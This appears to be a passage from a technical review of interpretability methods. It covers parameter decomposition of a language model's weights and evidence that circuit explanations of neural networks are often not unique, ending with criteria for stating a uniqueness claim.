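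The image classifier was the clearest success. It had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, one direction distinguished animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole model did, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Setting that direction to the average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the model relies on the direction, although an improvement is not surprising because the intervention uses the true label.

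In GPT-2 small, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain the texts that activated it moderately. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of interactions while increasing the loss by less than 0.1, but the remaining graph was too dense to read. They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions.

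The failure on language models shows that removing unused directions is not enough to make a language model readable. It does not rule out the general proposal, because the method removes only some kinds of degeneracy and keeps the number of features low.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition avoids the limit on the number of features by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which any one input needs only a few of them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, has three training goals:

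- The components must add up to the original weights.
- On each input, the components with the largest estimated effect must reproduce the output by themselves.
- Each component should have low rank. Since rank is hard to optimize, the method penalizes a power of the singular values below 1.

In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found one component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The method also worked on a model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, although some components computed part of a second function. It needed careful tuning, and each component could be as large as the whole network.

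Later versions are cheaper. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces uvᵀ, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. A second neural network looks at the model's activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. A piece with g = 0 should be removable there without affecting the output. During training, each piece is multiplied by a mask

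m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. An important piece stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) draws r at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that random draws miss rare combinations that badly change the output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the values of r that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them.

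Testing many combinations of removed components prevents false explanations. Suppose a decomposition contains two extra components, 5 and −5, for the same weight. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so they cannot both count as unimportant. Testing combinations also rules out a lookup table with one component per training example. Each component would reproduce the output on its own example, but would disrupt the output on other examples if it were partly switched on.

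VPD penalizes the number of important pieces and adds a further penalty on pieces that are important often. Without the second penalty, one piece could combine two unrelated mechanisms without being penalized for it. For a piece needed at N positions, the second penalty is proportional to N log₂(1 + N) when all importances are 0 or 1. Leaving out the constant factor, the penalty is about 4,480 for one piece needed at 500 positions and about 3,990 in total for two pieces needed at 250 each. A last penalty discourages a large remainder, which is the part of the weights that the pieces do not account for.

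Removing unused parameters from the explanation removes some of the freedom to change weights without affecting the network's output on the data. For example, if the data contains only positive x, the second neuron in ReLU(x) + 5ReLU(−x) always outputs zero, so the explanation can omit its weights, including the arbitrary factor of 5.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all the attention and neuron matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, but not to its embeddings. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were in use at the end, and an average token needed 205 of them. Making between half and four times as many pieces available hardly changed the number in use, whereas comparable activation-based descriptions grew roughly in line with the number of features available.

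The short description is less accurate than the original model, which had a loss of 2.71. Using all the pieces but no remainder gave a loss of 2.72. Using only the pieces marked as important at each token gave 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

Many pieces had recognizable roles. One key piece in the second layer was important on the word "it", and another on words such as "there" that often come before "is". Judging by the size of their weights in each attention head, all the query and key pieces in that layer spanned more than one head. Size is weak evidence, because rescaling a head's queries and keys changes it. Better evidence comes from a query piece and a key piece that together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention, and removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores did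 so in every head that had attended to recent tokens. An analysis that treats each head as a unit would split this mechanism across several heads.

The pieces were only moderately consistent between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. The match is closer than 0.28 may suggest, because the cosine between rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their two directions, which averaged 0.48 and 0.52 when matched separately. But many pieces had no close match. Transcoders, which describe activations with a long list of features, reached 0.61 to 0.81 with their usual training. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition.

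Robustness was the larger weakness. They attacked the decomposition with a new search for damaging masks and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions:

| Attack steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing pieces marked as unimportant can therefore make the model much worse than uniform guessing.

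Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because unused mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel. If 10,000 unused mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random, their sum is typically about 1 in magnitude, but an attacker who removes only the negative ones leaves a sum of about 50. To limit this, they made the attacker use one set of values for r across 128 text sequences, so the damage at 320 steps does not result from tailoring the masks to one sentence. They expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

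The choice of test also affects how short an explanation looks. The researchers searched for a small set of pieces that was sufficient for the model to predict a closing angle bracket. Without an attacker, they found 14 pieces that made the right prediction but failed completely under attack. For a closely related bracket prediction, a search that included an attacker kept 162 pieces.

They also edited the model by changing one piece's write direction so that the model would complete text emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They chose the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so this test does not show how well such edits work in general.

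### What a change of basis does to the pieces

Suppose W_V is a sum of pieces u_c v_cᵀ and W_O a sum of pieces a_c b_cᵀ. A change of basis G inside the head carries every piece along:

GW_V = Σ (Gu_c)v_cᵀ and W_O G⁻¹ = Σ a_c(G⁻ᵀb_c)ᵀ

Each new piece still has rank one. If the same masks multiply the pieces before and after the change, G and G⁻¹ still cancel, so the output is the same for every choice of masks. Every loss that compares outputs is also unchanged, including losses measured under adversarial attack. If a piece spans several heads, the part in each head is transformed by that head's change of basis. The same holds for queries and keys, but only for changes of basis that rotary position embeddings allow.

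In the earlier 2×2 example, W_V = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], W_O is the identity and G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. W_V can be split into two pieces, [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The change of basis turns the second piece into [[0, 1], [0, 1]]. Removing the second piece makes the product W_O W_V equal to [[2, 0], [0, 0]] both before and after the change of basis.

Masking a single weight, however, can have different effects in equivalent heads. Setting the bottom-right entry of W_V to zero gives the product [[2, 0], [0, 0]] in the original head. In the rewritten head, it gives [[2, 1], [0, 0]], so the first output still receives input 2. Methods that look for a small network by masking individual weights can therefore find different networks in two equivalent models.

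Penalties on the size of weights also depend on the basis. The change raises the second piece's singular value from 1 to √2 but leaves its rank the same. The attribution-based method penalizes singular values, so it can favor different decompositions of equivalent networks. VPD's only penalty of this kind is on the remainder Δ, whose squared size changes when Δ becomes GΔ, unless Δ is zero.

| Quantity | Rotation inside a head | Any invertible change of basis |
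|---|---|---|
| Output after masking pieces | Same | Same |
| Rank of a piece | Same | Same |
| Singular values of a piece | Same | Can change |
| Size of the remainder | Same | Can change |
| Output after masking a single weight | Can change | Can change |

Even with no remainder, two training runs on equivalent networks could end with different pieces. The importance network receives activations from inside the heads, and a change of basis alters these activations. VPD first rescales each activation vector to a standard size, so the importance network's first layer can undo any rotation exactly but not every stretch. The optimizer, a version of Adam, also depends on the coordinates. An analyst could measure how much the pieces differ by decomposing a copy of the network rewritten in another basis, transforming its pieces back, and comparing them with the original network's pieces.

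Parameter decomposition also leaves hidden symmetries in place. For example, ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) + 2 equals x, a function with no special point at 2. But the first output weight matters only when x is above 2, and the second only when x is below 2, and a decomposition would correctly show this. It describes the mechanism in one set of weights, including details, such as the split at 2, that the function does not determine.

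### What counts as simple

These methods assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, since otherwise there would be nothing to leave out. They also assume that a simple mechanism has low rank, but a low-rank matrix can combine several mechanisms. In one theoretical construction, eight separate circuits that are never active together add up to a single rank-one matrix. VPD penalizes frequent use to try to separate such circuits, which further assumes that a mechanism needed less often is simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of simplicity and chose these penalties partly because the penalties worked in experiments.

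Rank also depends on how the architecture divides the computation into layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges that a mechanism spread over two layers can count as more complex than one that does essentially the same thing in a single layer. Two networks that implement the same algorithm could therefore have different decompositions because the algorithm is laid out differently across their layers.

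The penalties reduce the number of weights in use, but the calculation those weights perform can remain complicated. The 205 pieces needed at a typical token still act through softmax and GELU, and a reader has to work out how they combine there. VPD's diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but they don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

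## Judging a claim that the explanation is unique

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, meaning the part of a network that performs it. The phrase implies that no other explanation would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) collected examples of this usage from six papers but knew of no work on circuits that states the assumption explicitly.

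Whether an explanation is unique depends on the answers to three separate questions:

| Question | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|
| Does the function fix the weights? | A theorem that settings with the same outputs on every input differ only by known symmetries, and a check that the network is not an exception |
| Do the weights fix the explanation? | A test that only one account of these weights can pass, or a rule for choosing among the accounts that pass |
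| Does behaviour on the data fix either? | Inputs on which the rival functions differ, and a tolerance small enough to detect the difference |

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If a tanh network meets Sussmann's conditions, its function fixes its weights up to reordering and sign flips, but an analyst may still be able to describe those weights in several ways. More than one function may also fit the data. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent reached six different networks, which fall into two families that compute different functions. XOR specifies the output at only four points, so the functions can differ everywhere else.

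### One claim for a whole orbit

Exact symmetries are the least serious threat to uniqueness. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3072! equivalent orderings of its neurons, but a single claim that holds under every ordering covers them all. Two explanations that differ only in numbering, scale or basis are equivalent, like the same distance given in miles and in kilometres.

The same approach works for a hidden symmetry once someone has found it. For the pair of ReLU neurons whose switching point can be anywhere, the claim "the two neurons together pass x through unchanged" is true wherever that point is. The claim omits the switching point, but the function does not determine it.

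### Two neurons that share one output weight

The harder case is a flat region of the loss, where the weights can move and individual neurons can change roles while the behaviour stays the same. Take two neurons that both compute ReLU(x) and divide an output weight of 1 between them:

a ReLU(x) + (1 − a) ReLU(x)

The output is ReLU(x) for any a, but what each neuron does depends on a:

| Statement | a = 1 | a = ½ | a = 2 |
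|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the second neuron has no effect | true | false | false |
| The neurons contribute equally | false | true | false |
| The second neuron cancels part of the first one's output | false | false | true |
| The output weights add up to 1 | true | true | true |
| The network computes ReLU(x) | true | true | true |

No reordering or rescaling turns a = 1 into a = ½. But the last two statements hold along the whole path and together fully describe what the pair does, so reporting the total instead of the two shares loses no information about the function.

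Now let the neurons read different inputs, x₁ and x₂, which happen to be equal throughout the data:

a ReLU(x₁) + (1 − a) ReLU(x₂)

On the data, the output still does not depend on a, but at (1, 0) the output is a. The output weights still add up to 1, but this total no longer determines how the network responds when its inputs differ. The claim "the network relies on x₁ alone" is true at a = 1 and false at a = ½, and it cannot be tested from behaviour on the data, which is the same for both values.

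Anyone can settle the question by reading a from the weights. But the answer describes one network at one point in training. Another run could end at a different a, and a may change even within a single run. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) describes how redundant parameters create a continuous set of equally good solutions, which allows a network's hidden activations to drift during training.

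### Letting a rule pick the solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom such a set allows in linear networks with one hidden layer. As they took a random walk through the optimal solutions, the weights and hidden activations changed continuously while the outputs stayed the same. In one task, they found an optimal solution whose hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant when plotted.

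A rule that selects among the solutions removes most of this freedom. If the sum of squared weights must be as small as possible, the hidden vectors can still rotate, but their inner product is fixed for every pair of inputs. The same is true if the rule minimizes the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights, but the two rules generally fix different inner products.

In a simple example, two separate channels each have one input weight and one output weight. The first must turn an input of 4 into 1, and the second must turn 1 into 2. In the first channel, the weights must multiply to ¼. The smallest such weights are ½ and ½, which give a hidden value of 4 × ½ = 2. Under the second rule, the hidden value and the output weight must multiply to 1, so both are 1. The same calculation for the second channel gives a hidden value of √2 under both rules.

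| Rule | Squared hidden value, first channel | Squared hidden value, second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 4 | 2 |
| Smallest activations and output weights | 1 | 2 |

Each rule gives a unique answer, but the rules differ on which input produces the stronger hidden response. An analyst who calls a representation unique because it is the "simplest" therefore has to say which quantity it minimizes.

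Some practical requirements also narrow the range of possible solutions. Braun and colleagues show that a network must use hidden activations that reflect the task if it has to withstand random noise in its weights, but not if it only has to withstand noise in its inputs or perform well on new data.

### Many accounts of one set of weights

In these examples the weights change. Méloux and colleagues kept them fixed and counted how many explanations passed the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which made it small enough to search exhaustively, and tried two strategies:

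- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept those that made no errors. For each one, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the activations of its neurons.
- **Algorithm first.** They started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted.

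The first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers tried only two formulas with the second strategy, and both had perfect matches, for a total of 159.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with a formula. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

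Some of these interpretations conflict less than one would expect from the totals. In one XOR network that Méloux and colleagues list in detail, a first-layer neuron can stand for "not both inputs are 1" or for "neither input is 1", depending on where one puts the threshold between false and true. The neuron has three activation levels, for zero, one and two inputs equal to 1, and a true-or-false variable has to merge two of them. Reporting all three levels would cover both interpretations. Two other interpretations assign different logic gates to a later neuron, but the gates would give different outputs only if both network inputs were 1 and neither was, which is impossible.

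This does not explain away the 85 circuits, which use different neurons and connections. Removing symmetries would not reduce their number either, because the search already ran on a single setting of the weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network turns each circuit into a matching circuit with the same outputs, since a deleted weight stays zero, so the number of perfect circuits does not change.

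### Several circuits in a language model

Language models can also have several circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched for a circuit that could do this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty on reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both were right every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

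The test was lenient because a circuit only had to rank one name above the other. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of target with a stricter one, matching the model's probabilities for all tokens. The smallest overlap between runs was 6.4% with the lenient target and 34% with the stricter one. Part of the multiplicity therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour.

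Another source is the habit of looking for the smallest sufficient set of parts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions. To answer "Scar" to one question, the model first had to identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*. Giving the 12 neurons the activations they have when the model is asked only for the hero usually made it answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the neurons. For some of the questions where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

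This can happen if the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to erase it, so there are 495 smallest sets, many with no neuron in common. If the lead is 6.5, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven share at least two. Yavuz's measurements fit this fairly well, with roughly additive effects. Subsets with no neuron in common existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

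In the arithmetic example, "these four neurons change the answer" is one of 495 equally good claims, all of which follow from the single claim that each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

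To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. So the search in the copying task had probably kept different connections from a redundant set.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found the opposite for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Pairs of circuits agreed on which examples they got right barely more often than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, many of these circuits did the task badly. The smallest were right only 51% of the time, so there was little shared success to detect. The larger ones were right up to 95% of the time, but even their errors rarely coincided. The tasks and search methods differ, so both results can be correct. An analyst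 who finds two circuits has to test whether each works where the other does before calling them two mechanisms.

### How the analyst's choices change the answer

Mahale's main experiment measured how often competent analysts would disagree if they studied the same model with the same software. Mahale ran it because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. The experiment varied seven choices, using only options from published work. These included the search method, the way to replace deleted activations, the score for judging a circuit and the wording of the prompts. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its main location in the model and its size.

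Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers. The most influential of the seven choices was the score for judging circuits. If everyone used the same score, the statements would still differ 59.4% of the time.

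Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement. The statements about layers still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search finds something real about the model, but two analysts using it could not be confident of agreeing. The study covers one model and one task.

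Other work shows how particular choices matter:

- **The intervention.** Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.
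- **The unit.** According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.
- **What counts as part of the circuit.** Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, and not just the selected connections, can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
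- **The examples.** *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

### The case that degeneracy helps

Bushnaq and colleagues see degeneracy as an opportunity. In the example where two neurons both compute ReLU(x), only the sum of their output weights affects the output. The effective parameter count for these weights is therefore 1, and the network's behaviour determines the sum exactly. On this view, the more the weights can vary without changing the output, the fewer numbers an explanation needs, and the better the data determine those numbers. Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to whole networks.

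This view has some support from statistics. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, penalizes each model for its number of parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues cite Watanabe's proof that for degenerate models, the formula should use twice the learning coefficient instead. So for predicting new data, the effective count measures a model's complexity better than the number of weights does.

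But a short description is not necessarily the only one. In the version of the example with inputs x₁ and x₂, which description is chosen can depend on the tolerance, the data and the measure of simplicity.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ typically differ by 0.01 on the data instead of being exactly equal. Raising a from ½ to 1 changes the output by about 0.005 and the behavioural loss by about 0.000025. If the tolerance is 0.0001, every a from 0 to 1 is acceptable, and only the sum of the output weights matters. If the tolerance is 0.00000001, the data fix a to within about 0.01, and both weights matter. Neither tolerance is wrong, but they lead to different explanations.

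Data can have the same effect. Examples with x₁ = x₂ leave the value of a undetermined, however many there are, but a single example at (1, 0) determines it if the outputs must match exactly.

Different measures of simplicity give different results. Suppose both input weights stay at 1. Using the fewest neurons means a = 0 or a = 1, and these two explanations contradict each other about which input the network reads. Minimizing the sum of squared output weights gives a = ½, so the network reads both. If the penalty also covers the input weights, and each neuron can be rescaled to give its input and output weights equal norms, the total is 2a + 2(1 − a) = 2 for every a from 0 to 1, so minimizing it does not determine a.

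Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit would settle which explanation is right, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### What a uniqueness claim must state

Some uses of an explanation don't require it to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which treat different quantities as basic but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can use any intervention that works reliably, but an explanation chosen arbitrarily from several isn't enough to certify that the model ignores x₂.

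A claim that an explanation is unique should state four things:

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Which changes of the weights leave the explanation the same, and which exceptions the analyst has ruled out | Differences in numbering, scale or basis look like different mechanisms |
| Inputs | Whether the claim covers every possible input, a particular dataset or an average over a distribution | The explanation may fail on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ |
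| Tolerance | How much the outputs may change, and whether this means all probabilities or only the preferred answer | A looser test lets more circuits pass |
| Selection rule | Which kinds of explanation were candidates, how the analyst tested them, and what decided between those that passed | Another analyst's reasonable choices lead to a different circuit |

The selection rule needs the most detail, because it includes the unit of analysis, the intervention and the score. Mahale's protocol is a useful model. The analyst lists the defensible choices in advance, with a source for each, and reports the share that leads to the most common conclusion. If the analyst tolerates 20% disagreement, that share must be at least 80%; Mahale found 41.1%. If several explanations remain, the analyst should report all of them.

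For the network with inputs x₁ and x₂, a complete claim could read: "If x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, the outputs must stay exactly the same, and both input weights are held at 1, then a = ½ is the only solution, up to reordering the neurons, with the smallest sum of squared output weights." This claim is true if the data include a positive input. If the selection rule were "the fewest neurons" instead, both a = 0 and a = 1 would qualify, so the claim of uniqueness would be false.
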